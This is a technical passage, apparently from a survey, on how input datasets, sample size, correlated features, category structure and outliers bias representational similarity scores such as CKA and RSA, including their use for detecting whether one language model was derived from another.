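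The first term adds up products over pairs of different inputs. The other two handle the centering without reintroducing self-pairs. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in the numerator and again in the denominator, where each model is paired with itself. For unrelated data it averages about zero, so individual scores can be negative. On Murphy and colleagues' shuffled recordings it was zero. With the correct pairing, a small positive score remained for functional MRI and none for MEG. Wang and colleagues report debiased CKA in their study of token positions because the plain score rose when they added noise to the activations or shuffled them.

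Debiasing for too few inputs doesn't correct for missing neurons. If researchers record only some of the neurons, as they do with electrodes in a brain, the debiased score tends to be too low. By Chun and colleagues' approximation, if we recorded 200 neurons from each of two perfectly aligned populations with a participation ratio of 300, the score would be 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for this by also leaving out pairs that match a neuron with itself. This matters less in artificial networks, where we can usually record the whole layer.

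Some bias remains even then, because CKA is a ratio, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong and colleagues proved that no estimator based on sampled neurons can be unbiased for CKA in every case. In their proof, a share $p$ of one model's neurons carries the feature that the other model encodes. Any estimator's expected value is a polynomial in $p$, but the true CKA, $p/\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}$, is not. Chun and colleagues found that this remaining bias is much smaller than the bias from missing neurons.

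### Did one language model come from another?

Model provenance is a good test of how much this matters in practice. Companies that release a model's weights may want to know whether someone else's model is a modified copy. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed running 200 prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer falsely, through both models and computing plain linear CKA at layer 18. Models derived from Llama-2-7b scored 0.997 against it on average, and unrelated models scored 0.222.

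Their checks show both causes of a changed score. When they increased the number of TruthfulQA prompts from 10 to 1,000, the scores of unrelated models fell and then settled, mostly after 200 to 300 prompts, as we would expect if small samples bias scores upward. The gap between derived and unrelated models also shrank from about 0.8 on TruthfulQA to about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about social groups. They varied the number of prompts in the same way on each dataset, so the difference in text more likely explains the smaller gap. *SELF* (2025) also reports that scores for Llama-2-7b and seven unrelated models vary widely across five datasets, with a peak of 0.678 on movie reviews.

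In October 2026, Tang, Wu and colleagues argued in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that REEF's setting overstates similarity. On unrelated random data with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, they got a plain CKA of 0.976 and a debiased CKA of 0.001. They then applied REEF to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven language models, counting the two versions of a model as related. Plain CKA averaged 0.718 for unrelated pairs and 0.843 for related ones. Debiasing lowered these averages to 0.646 and 0.801.

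The bias was therefore fairly small for actual models, about 0.07 for unrelated pairs. The random data are close to a worst case because they vary equally in every direction. Most of the similarity between unrelated models remained after debiasing, and scores for related and unrelated pairs still overlapped. Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.685 against the unrelated Qwen2.5-7b and 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version. Sample size cannot explain why Tang and colleagues' unrelated models scored so much higher than Zhang and colleagues', since both studies used 200 TruthfulQA prompts. The reason may be that they tested different models, though preprocessing could matter too. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) follows a REEF convention of dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, which changes how much each neuron counts.

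On a larger set of 56 models, REEF's cut-off of 0.5 identified all 98 related pairs but also labeled all 672 unrelated pairs as related. Rankings were more reliable in *Beyond QA Matching*, where REEF placed the right source model first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. The cut-off fails when even unrelated pairs score above it, but the true source can still rank first.

Tang and colleagues' alternative, TrFP, compares how activations change from layer to layer. For each prompt and layer, it records three numbers:

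- how far the layer moves the activation vector, relative to the vector's length;
- how much this relative movement differs from that of the previous layer;
- how far the vector has moved in total since the first layer.

TrFP subtracts the average over prompts at each layer, rescales the three numbers, and takes the cosine between the two models' triples for each prompt. It then averages these cosines over prompts and layers, matching layers by relative depth. Each cosine compares three numbers rather than thousands, so wide layers don't inflate it as they do CKA. On the same 56 models, related pairs averaged 0.887 and unrelated pairs 0.248, and the cut-off of 0.5 classified every pair correctly.

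TrFP still depends on the prompts. Tang and colleagues found that its scores varied across five datasets, although the related model always scored well above the unrelated ones. In another experiment, they fine-tuned two models to lower their TrFP similarity to the originals on 200 TruthfulQA prompts. The similarity fell toward −1 on those prompts but stayed above 0.5 on 200 ToxiGen prompts. A fine-tuned model and its original would therefore count as unrelated on one dataset and related on the other, and that difference is far too large to be explained by sampling.

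### How many inputs are enough?

For one measure, there is now a theoretical answer to how sampling error shrinks. Centered kernel distance (CKD) uses the same dot products as CKA, but takes the average squared difference between them instead of their cosine:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{A(x)\cdot A(x')}{N_A}-\frac{B(x)\cdot B(x')}{N_B}\right)^2\right],$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of neurons. Unlike CKA, its square has an unbiased estimator, which leaves out repeated inputs and repeated neurons. In November 2026, Xiong and colleagues proved that the variance of this estimator is at most

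$$C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N_A}+\frac{1}{N_B}.$$

With 200 prompts and 8,192 neurons per model, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0052, of which the prompts account for 0.0050. Doubling the prompts nearly halves $\varepsilon$, while doubling the neurons reduces it by only 2%. Xiong and colleagues recommend using about as many inputs as neurons, which here would mean thousands of prompts. But they model the recorded neurons as a random sample from a larger population, so their recommendation applies less directly when we record a whole layer.

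$\varepsilon$ has no term for the complexity of the inputs, so estimating the distance on photographs need not take vastly more inputs than on simple patterns, although it would in many other estimation problems. In networks trained on ImageNet, the variance shrank at a similar rate on ImageNet and on a different image collection. The distance itself can still differ between the two.

We can't use the bound to calculate how many inputs we need, because Xiong and colleagues did not try to find a tight value for the constant $C$. This constant also grows if some inputs produce extreme activations. Multiplying one model's activations by ten changes CKD but not CKA. In their experiments, however, the variance of CKA didn't consistently follow the same pattern, so anyone using CKA has to measure its spread directly.

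### Comparing the spread with the shift

Suppose we have 2,000 news articles and 2,000 programs, and want to know whether two models' similarity really differs between them.

1. Split the articles at random into two halves of 1,000. Compute debiased CKA on each half and record the difference. Repeat this a few hundred times, then do the same with the programs.
2. Draw 1,000 articles and 1,000 programs at random, and record the difference between their scores. Repeat this as often as before.
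3. Compare the two sets of differences. If the typical difference between articles and programs is larger than nearly all the differences within each set, the distribution is the likely cause.

Using 1,000 inputs every time keeps sample size from causing the shift. We can also compute the scores with 250 and 500 inputs. If they keep falling as inputs are added, some bias probably remains. To test whether A is more similar to B than to C, we can apply the same steps to CKA(A, B) minus CKA(A, C), computing both scores on the same inputs because an unusual sample may shift both in the same direction.

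Splitting the inputs into halves is safer here than the bootstrap, which draws inputs with replacement. If we draw $n$ times from $n$ inputs, about $n-1$ of the ordered pairs of different draws will contain the same input twice. That is almost as many as the $n$ self-pairs that debiasing removed, so most of the bias comes back. Xiong and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for estimating the variance of CKD, but suggest a permutation test instead when the distance is close to zero.

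Published checks often do only the first step. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) resampled 500 to 5,000 image-text pairs 1,000 times at each size and found stable CKA values. All the pairs came from one pool of 5,000, so this is evidence about sampling error but not about other kinds of images. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) comes closer to the full test. It reports a CKA gap of 0.067 between hard and easy problems, and a variance below 0.008 across random subsets of at least 100 of the 200 problems in each domain. A variance of 0.008 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09, which is larger than the gap, so the reported limit alone doesn't rule out sampling error. The actual spread may be much smaller, and averaging over many model pairs would reduce it further.

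Even the full test can't detect the effect of inputs that are missing from the pool. If requests for help with a crime make up one in 10,000 prompts, a random pool of 2,000 prompts has about an 82% chance of containing none. The scores might then agree closely across every split even if the two models represent those requests very differently.

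## How often do scores and rankings change with the dataset?

Similarity scores change with almost any change of dataset, while rankings of model pairs are more stable. The largest test of this is *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025), which compared the same 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Thirty of the models were supervised (trained on labeled images), 20 were self-supervised (trained on unlabeled images), and 14 were image-text models (trained to match images with text). The datasets ranged from broad collections such as ImageNet to narrower ones of flowers, pets, aircraft, satellite photographs and medical images.

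Ciernik and colleagues computed linear CKA on each dataset for all 2,016 pairs of models, using one late layer from each model. They then correlated the two lists of scores for each pair of datasets. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

A shift common to all the scores would not affect this correlation, but the level of the scores also changed with the dataset. For example, many supervised models were similar to one another on photographs of pets but dissimilar on ImageNet.

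Sampling error probably explains little of this variation. Ciernik and colleagues used up to 10,000 images per dataset, and when they drew 500 different sets of 10,000 from ImageNet, linear CKA barely changed for any pair of six representative models. They ran this check only on ImageNet, so it is weaker evidence about the smaller datasets.

### How many rankings would reverse?

A correlation of 0.756 still allows many reversals. As a rough guide, suppose the scores on two datasets follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. If we pick two model pairs at random, the chance that the same one scores higher on both datasets is

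$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which is 0.77 for $r = 0.756$. Nearly one comparison in four would therefore reverse.

The risk is much higher for close comparisons. If one model pair leads another by $g$ standard deviations on the first dataset, the chance that it trails on the second is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{r\,g}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 47% for a lead of 0.1 standard deviations, 21% for a lead of 1 and 5% for a lead of 2. Real CKA scores aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only approximate, but they show why a large lead on one dataset is decent evidence about another and a small lead is almost none.

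### Why mid-range scores moved most

Scores varied little between datasets for model pairs whose average was very high or very low, and varied most for pairs in the middle. This is partly because CKA can't exceed 1, so a pair that averages 0.95 can't score far above its average on any dataset. Scores between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is 0.50 for a mean of 0.5 and 0.22 for a mean of 0.95.

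Ciernik and colleagues tested whether the pattern arose because scores crowd near 1. They applied two transformations that spread out high scores, arccosine and tangent, and the pattern became stronger. But the transformed scores still have a maximum and a minimum, so this test doesn't completely rule out the arithmetic explanation.

The formula for CKA suggests another reason, which is that the dataset matters most when two models share some features but not others, because it determines how much weight the shared ones get. In the earlier example, the CKA of two models that shared only positivity fell from 0.99 to 0.07 when the texts changed. A model compared with a copy of itself would have scored 1 on both sets of texts, and two models with no property in common would have scored 0 on both if the properties stayed uncorrelated.

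### Which models and datasets disagreed

Relative similarities were most consistent across datasets among self-supervised models and least consistent between image-text models and supervised models. Architecture had little effect on consistency, and model size had some.

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions push models toward features that suit particular categories and work less well on other images. Their two other explanations are that the layer they read from self-supervised models may be further from the model's task than the layers they read from the other models, and that self-supervised models learn from a wider variety of tasks.

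That variety could raise the correlation for a purely statistical reason. If some self-supervised pairs score 0.2 and others 0.9, changes of 0.1 will rarely alter their order. Image-text models are mostly very similar to one another, so the same changes could reorder many of their pairs. Some image-text pairs had quite stable scores across datasets, even though self-supervised pairs had more consistent rankings. A finding that two image-text models are similar might therefore hold on other datasets even if the ranking of the most similar pairs does not.

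The effect of the training objective is also hard to separate from that of the training data, because only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was supervised. Ciernik and colleagues repeated the analysis with comparisons centered on six models, a convolutional network and a transformer for each objective, and again found the most consistent results in comparisons with self-supervised models. This controls for architecture and size, but not fully for data.

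Rankings agreed most between datasets of the same kind, such as two broad collections of everyday objects. Rankings on aircraft photographs, retinal scans and microscope images of tissue matched few of the others. Even the ImageNet rankings were somewhat inconsistent with those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small pictures of ordinary things. So a ranking based on everyday photographs is weak evidence about the ranking on medical images.

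### Does similarity predict performance?

Ciernik and colleagues tested whether a similarity score can predict if two models perform equally well. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and recorded its accuracy. For each dataset, they then correlated the CKA of every pair of models with the difference in their accuracy.

On most datasets with a single subject, such as flowers or pets, the correlation between two models' similarity and the gap in their accuracies was strongly negative, meaning that more similar models had closer accuracies. The correlation was consistently weak on specialized datasets, such as medical images, and varied widely among broad datasets. ImageNet had the weakest negative correlation of all. Many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations on ImageNet, but no such pairs appeared on the single-subject datasets examined most closely.

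Their explanation is that broad datasets allow more ways to succeed. One model might recognize a boat by its hull and another by the water around it, and both would usually be right. Models have fewer useful features for telling apart two species of flower, so the accurate ones end up alike. Pascal VOC fits this account. It is a broad dataset, but its images are cropped tightly around each object, which removes much of the background, and its similarity scores behaved more like those of a single-subject dataset. However, some of the models had also trained on ImageNet and may have learned features that help only there. Under either explanation, a link between performance and similarity on one dataset is limited support for the claim that better models converge.

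*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) found a more stable result with language models. Potter and colleagues had 23 models play cooperative games in 276 pairings, including each model with itself. They measured CKA separately on encyclopedia text (WikiText), two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and TruthfulQA. The WikiText and GSM8K scores agreed less well than those from other datasets, but more similar models cooperated better whichever dataset supplied the scores. In a game where one model guesses a word from the other's hint, an increase in CKA from 0 to 1 corresponded to 88% more correct guesses with WikiText and 58% to 63% more with the other three datasets.

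Potter and colleagues contrast this with the results of Ciernik and colleagues, but the two experiments test different things. Changing the dataset in the vision study changed both the similarity scores and the task the models performed. The games stayed the same in the language study, so changing the text changed only the similarity scores. The link between similarity and cooperation could therefore hold across different texts even if similarity predicts performance on only some tasks.

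### A case where the right answer is known

When two datasets rank models differently, we usually can't tell which ranking is right. Khaous and Wisniewski avoided this problem by studying vowels. Vowels differ mainly in two resonances of the vocal tract, which depend on how high and how far back the tongue is. Standard signal processing can measure both resonances from a recording, which gives a map of the vowels that doesn't depend on the models being tested.

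They tested 27 representations on recordings in 15 languages, including pretrained speech models, audio codecs, spectral features computed without training, and networks with random weights. For each representation, they averaged the activations for each vowel and used RSA to compare the distances between vowels with those on the acoustic map. A higher score means the two sets of distances are more similar.

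To see how much the choice of vowels matters, they drew random subsets of the 28 English vowel categories in their transcription, 500 at each of several sizes. For each subset, they measured how far HuBERT-large, a self-supervised speech model, scored above a set of spectral features. With five vowels, HuBERT-large led by 0.0545 on average. But the leads from two random sets of five vowels would differ by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the average lead.

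The table shows how this changes with the number of vowels. The second column gives the average number of vowels that two random subsets share, which is $k^2/28$ for subsets of size $k$. The last two columns show how well the rankings from two subsets agree, first for all 27 representations and then without the random networks and other controls.

| Vowels in each subset | Vowels shared by two subsets | Average lead | Standard deviation of lead | Rank correlation, all 27 | Rank correlation, 16 without controls |
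|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.055 | 0.144 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 5.1 | 0.059 | 0.047 | – | – |
| 14 | 7.0 | – | – | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 14.3 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The average lead barely changes with the number of vowels we include, but the lead in any one subset depends heavily on which vowels it contains. If the leads were normally distributed, the spectral features would come out ahead in about 35% of five-vowel subsets and fewer than 1% of twenty-vowel subsets. The rankings also become much more stable as the subsets grow, partly because two subsets of 20 share most of their vowels. But two subsets of 14 share only half, and their rankings still agree well.

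Small sets give unstable results partly because they contain so little information. Replacing one of five vowels changes four of the ten distances between them, whereas replacing one of fourteen changes only 13 of 91. This problem arises in practice, since the Spanish recordings have only five vowel categories and the Mandarin recordings have seven.

A researcher wouldn't choose vowels at random, so Khaous and Wisniewski repeated the comparison using only subsets whose vowels were about as spread out as those of a real language. For five vowels, the standard deviation of the lead fell from 0.144 to 0.113, still twice the average lead. Four statistics describing how well a subset covers the vowel space explained only about a tenth of the variation in the lead. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore recommend listing every category in a comparison, because a summary such as "five well-spaced vowels"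 isn't enough to predict the result.

### Changes that favor some models

Grouping the inputs differently can also raise some models' scores more than others'. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into 12 broader categories, scores rose by 0.077 on average. The six weakest representations gained 0.123 and the six strongest gained 0.028. The lead of a strong self-supervised model over its random-weight counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. The strong model still ranked higher, but the same change might have reversed a smaller lead.

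Excluding short recordings of vowels had a similar effect. Researchers often discard these because their resonances are hard to measure, but there is no standard cut-off. In Polish, the one language where the spectral features beat the self-supervised model, raising the cut-off from 0 to 100 milliseconds reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that the cut-off would affect scores most where it changed the mix of vowels most. But across languages, the correlation between the change in mix and the effect on scores was only 0.12, so checking the mix of inputs can't replace recomputing the scores.

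The ranking of models changed little between the two cut-offs, with a correlation of 0.92, although the test covered only eight representations. The ranking of the fifteen languages by the self-supervised model's lead was less stable, with a correlation of only 0.51. A claim that a speech model represents Thai better than Turkish could therefore depend on a minor rule about which recordings to keep.

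The experiment with random subsets covers only English, and each row averages many recordings of the same vowel, so its figures don't transfer directly to comparisons with thousands of individual images or prompts. In those comparisons, replacing a few inputs rarely matters much, and the greater risk is that all the inputs are of one kind.

### How large a change is reasonable?

In *Wild Comparisons*, Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) compared models on inputs unlike the training data and on narrow parts of it, such as a single class. The similarity scores changed, but relative comparisons, such as whether A is more similar to B than C is, changed little "for reasonable datasets". They take this as evidence that similarity measures are a promising tool for analyzing real-world models. Klabunde and colleagues describe the same pattern in their survey. CKA and Procrustes scores shifted significantly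 with the type of input, but scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs were correlated.

This is compatible with what Ciernik and colleagues found. An average correlation of 0.756 means that relative similarities usually carry over in part from one dataset to another, and more so between ordinary collections of photographs. Brown and colleagues' conclusion is less secure for aircraft or medical images, if those count as reasonable datasets. Ciernik and colleagues also compared more models than earlier studies had, which creates more near-ties and so more rankings that a small change can reverse.

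How much scores change with the dataset also depends on the layer. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025), Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla compared ImageNet-trained networks on ordinary images and on 17 altered versions of them. The networks' early layers were about as similar on the altered images as on the originals, but their deeper layers became less similar the more the images differed from the training data. The researchers attribute this to early layers detecting edges and corners, which occur in almost any picture, while later layers detect features specific to the task. A stable score in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the networks' later layers will be similar on new inputs.

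An average similarity score can also hide disagreement about a minority of inputs. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) calculated a similarity score for each image, using pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When 10% of the test images were distorted, those images had lower scores than the other 90%. A dataset with a larger share of distorted images would give a lower average for the same two networks.

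Even a modest change in the mix of inputs can matter for a similarity score. A ranking is more likely to hold if the lead is large, the comparison includes many inputs and the new inputs resemble the old ones. In Tang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-1.7b scored only 0.011 higher against an unrelated model than against its own instruction-tuned version, so different prompts could easily put the related model first.

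## How can a dataset make different models look alike?

A dataset can give two models a high similarity score even if they respond to different features or have learned nothing. This can happen when the inputs already resemble one another, when different features occur together, when the inputs fall into obvious categories, or when a few extreme inputs outweigh the rest.

### Inputs that already resemble one another

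Two photographs of the sea have similar pixels, so the first few layers of almost any network respond to them similarly, even if the network's weights are random. CKA between two networks can then be high because both preserve the same similarities among the photographs.

We can see this in a layer that computes $A(x) = Wx$, where $W$ has $d$ rows of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The dot product of two activation vectors is $x^\top W^\top W x'$. In a wide layer, $W^\top W$ is close to $d$ times the identity matrix, so this is roughly $d\,(x\cdot x')$. Any other random layer gives roughly the same dot products, up to scale. Averaging over the random weights, the linear CKA of two such layers is approximately

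$$\frac{d}{d+\gamma+1},$$

where $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of the inputs themselves, or the effective number of directions in which they vary. Natural images have a low participation ratio because neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors. With 1,000 neurons and $\gamma = 20$, the score is 0.98. Adding images or debiasing wouldn't lower it, because this is the score for the whole distribution.

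In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in ResNets, a family of image classifiers. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one, and compared their first layers on 20 CIFAR-10 images. The random networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the trained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

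Their remedy is to subtract the part of each model's similarities that the inputs predict. Let $K_0$ be the table of dot products between the inputs and $K_A$ the table for model A's activations. Regression gives the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits $K_A$:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(K_0)_{ij}(K_A)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K_0)_{ij}^2}.$$

Deconfounded CKA replaces $K_A$ with $K_A - \hat\alpha K_0$, does the same for model B, removes any negative eigenvalues from the two tables, and then computes CKA. It was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained pair, which reverses the order.

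With only 20 pictures, small-sample bias probably raised the original scores too. But Cui and colleagues also ran a larger test, using the CIFAR-10 test set to compare a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They checked how many of these 50 pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth of the network's eight blocks of layers, none of the pairs did under plain CKA, but all of them did under deconfounded CKA. In the last four blocks, none did under either measure, perhaps because the two datasets contain different classes of objects.

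The correction also changed the sign of a correlation in a language experiment. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and compared each version with the original model on text in that version's language. The original had seen more English than any other language, so they expected it to differ more from the versions for languages less like English. The rank correlation between language similarity and model similarity was −0.23 with plain CKA and 0.72 with deconfounded CKA. The correction helped much less when they used the similarity between two networks to predict how close their accuracies would be on distorted images, raising the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

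Inputs with little structure would also expose the false match. For white noise the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, $\gamma$ is 3,072, and the score of our two random layers falls to about 0.25. However, similarity on white noise is weak evidence of similarity on photographs.

Deconfounding adds only about 0.4 seconds of computation per layer for 3,000 sentences. Its main drawback is that it can remove real agreement, since two models may both have learned to preserve a similarity present in the inputs. It also assumes that input similarity has a linear, additive effect, which may not hold in deeper layers. Cui and colleagues recommend it mainly for comparisons across several datasets, and expect plain CKA to lead to similar conclusions on a single dataset. Klabunde and colleagues have since called for research on what score to expect given how similar the inputs are, which would help without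 subtracting anything.

### Features that occur together

Suppose one model recognizes cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most pictures of cats show both, so the models respond to nearly the same pictures. As Jones explains in *a better index of similarity*, CKA will be high even though the models rely on different features. If each model had only one neuron, linear CKA would be the squared correlation between ears and tails, or 0.81 for a correlation of 0.9. Adding pictures that show only ears or only tails would lower CKA.

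Two systems that work differently can still get a high similarity score, which Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They call it a modulation effect when the score depends on which inputs we use. In their simplest example, each object is a point in a plane. One system compares objects by the distance between their points, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. Birds lie near (1, 8) and bicycles near (8, 1), so both systems separate them and their similarity tables are highly correlated. Dogs lie near (1, 1) and airplanes near (8, 8), which are far apart but in the same direction from the origin, so only the first system separates them and the correlation is low.

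Dujmović and colleagues then produced both effects in image classifiers. They trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and another on copies with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. The second network classified pictures perfectly with the pixel and no better than chance without it. The researchers put the pixels for two categories close together if the first network represented those categories similarly. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was then about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was low on pictures without the pixel, and it also fell sharply when the pixel positions didn't follow the first network's distances. In another experiment, a network that relied on a small patch matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

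These datasets were artificial, since the pixel positions came from the representations that the network was meant to match. Dujmović and colleagues therefore ran another experiment and arranged the pixels by ordinary category relations. They placed pixels for people and animals near one another and far from those for inanimate objects, and pixels for faces nearer to one another than to those for bodies. The resulting network matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score. Color or texture could follow the same relations in real photographs, since a dog looks more like a cat than like a ship in many ways. This makes false matches plausible, but it doesn't establish that they explain any published result, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge.

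Removing the pixel exposes the false match here, but in a real dataset we would have to guess which feature to remove. Dujmović and colleagues recommend experiments that vary one feature at a time, and know of no statistical method that completely eliminates unknown confounds in such complex data.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, proposed a way to separate features without listing them. The procedure, called representation inversion, has four steps:

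1. Take two pictures from different categories, such as a toucan and a cat.
2. Adjust the pixels of the toucan picture until model A's activations, in the layer before its output layer, match its activations for the cat. If A recognizes cats by their tails, this should produce a toucan with a cat's tail, because adding ears wouldn't bring the activations closer.
3. Repeat this for many pairs of pictures.
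4. Compute CKA between models A and B on the altered pictures.

Nine architectures had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but their similarity was much lower on the altered pictures. Klabunde and colleagues cite this drop as evidence that co-occurring features can inflate CKA.

Two models might get a low score on these pictures even if they use the same features on real cats. The adjustment may produce faint patterns that affect model A but not model B, and that don't look like a tail or occur in photographs. Jones and colleagues found that networks were more similar to others if they had been trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. We would expect this if faint patterns caused part of the drop, but it also fits their explanation that such training leads networks toward the same features. Inversion also requires access to model A's weights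 and a separate optimization for every picture, and the score can depend on which model's inversions we use.

In 2025, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* confirmed that more robust networks have highly similar representations in some settings, but the result wasn't consistent across datasets. The networks' predictions also didn't converge.

More recent work found that standard scores can miss internal differences even without a planted pixel. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and added a training objective that changed how the neurons were organized. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes score did not change significantly, but the networks differed in which parts of the input influenced their outputs. It would therefore be worth checking directly which features each model uses, even when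 their similarity is high on several datasets.

### Inputs from many categories

Any competent image classifier can separate dogs from cars, and this alone can produce a high CKA. To see how, split each activation vector into the mean for its category and the deviation from that mean. Suppose two models agree completely about the means and have unrelated deviations. With ten categories, the means can vary in nine directions, and we give each a variance of 4. Let the deviations vary in 50 directions, each with a variance of 1. Then

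$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{9\times 4^2}{9\times 4^2+50\times 1^2} = \frac{144}{194} \approx 0.74.$$

Deviations from the category means make up 58% of the variance, but CKA squares the variances, so the category means dominate the score. If every image came from one category, the means would not vary and the score would be 0.

*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) therefore argues that CKA on broad image sets mostly measures whether models can do the same task. Its evidence comes from a competition at Re-Align (2026), a workshop on representational alignment at the machine learning conference ICLR. Entrants could look for 1,000 images on which a pool of vision models had the lowest average CKA, or for the 20 models, out of 141, with the highest average CKA.

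*Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning image set, 1,000 pictures chosen from 6,250 of dogs and their wild relatives. The average CKA on it was 0.446. I don't think this isolates the effect of using a single broad category, because the entrants also ran a long search for the pictures that gave the lowest score. The pictures also still fell into categories, since ImageNet classifiers learn to separate 118 breeds of dog. Ciernik and colleagues found that many supervised models were more alike on pets than on ImageNet, so narrowing the subject doesn't always lower the score.

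*Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* describes the winners' search in the other half of the competition, which favored small convolutional networks, although the winners had expected vision transformers to be the most similar. The best 20 models had an average CKA of 0.759, compared with 0.556 for the competition's baseline. On the entrants' two sets of trial images, this group scored 0.68 and 0.65, while a group of transformers scored 0.49 and 0.39. *Dogs aren’t Cars* attributes this to the smallest models' limited capacity, which leaves little room for peculiarities of their own, so they mostly share the category distinctions that any competent classifier makes.

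The competition doesn't establish this hypothesis, though it is reasonable. The winning set includes VGG-11, which has about 130 million parameters, so small size can't be the whole explanation. A rival entry, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, attributes high similarity to choosing models from one architectural family, and reached 0.729 with a group of mostly convolutional networks. A better test would vary size within one architecture. We could also compare the same 20 models only on images of dogs, where their similarity should fall sharply if it comes mainly from broad categories.

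Images from one narrow category can expose this kind of false match, and they are easy to choose if we have labels. We can also keep the whole dataset and subtract each category's mean activation before computing CKA, but this requires enough images per category to estimate the means well. Both methods discard agreement about categories, which may be what we want to measure. Searching for the most revealing images takes more work, and the results may not transfer to other models. When the winners searched with 11 models, average CKA was 0.416 for those models but 0.453 for the competition's pool. With 25 models, the two figures were 0.441 and 0.446.

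### A few extreme inputs

A single input can dominate CKA if its activations are far enough from the rest. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated how large this effect can be. They take a model's centered activations and make a copy in which a share $\rho$ of the inputs stay where they are and the rest move a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

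$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma},$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the inputs that stay, $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length over all inputs, and $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of the activations.

CKA subtracts the mean, so moving one input has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way. With 10,000 inputs and $\gamma = 20$, moving one input of typical length far enough lowers the score from 1 to about 0.0004, even though the other 9,999 don't move.

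This is a limit, so it matters how far the input has to move. If it moves in a direction in which the other inputs don't vary, I calculate that CKA falls to 0.71 once it is about $\sqrt{n/\sqrt{\gamma}}$ times as far from the mean as a typical input. That is 47 times the typical distance for 10,000 inputs, but only about 7 times for 200. At 20 times the typical distance, CKA on 200 inputs is about 0.11.

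An outlier that two models share has the opposite effect. Suppose their activations are unrelated on 199 inputs, but one more input is far from the mean in both. Ignoring small-sample bias, the score is about 0.5 when that input is 7 times the typical distance from the mean, and 0.99 at 20 times. Davari and colleagues cite a similar case, in which Nguyen and colleagues traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics.

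Large shifts in activations needn't affect what the model does. A shift has no effect on the next layer if it is orthogonal to that layer's weights. Or suppose a model separates equal numbers of cats and dogs, and we move the whole dog class farther from the boundary. The same classifier still works with the same margin, but CKA between the old and new activations can fall as low as 0.18 if the difference between the class means accounts for 4% of the original variance and $\gamma = 20$. Davari and colleagues also changed the activations of trained networks to raise or lower CKA substantially, with little effect on the networks' outputs.

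To check whether a few extreme inputs are responsible for a high score, we can recompute it without the inputs farthest from the mean in either model. If removing five inputs out of 10,000 changes the verdict, the original score was a poor measure of similarity on the other 9,995. Debiased CKA also reduces the effect of a single outlier, because it excludes the outlier's pairing with itself, which causes most of that effect. It doesn't help much with a group of extreme inputs that resemble one another, because it still includes the pairs within the group.

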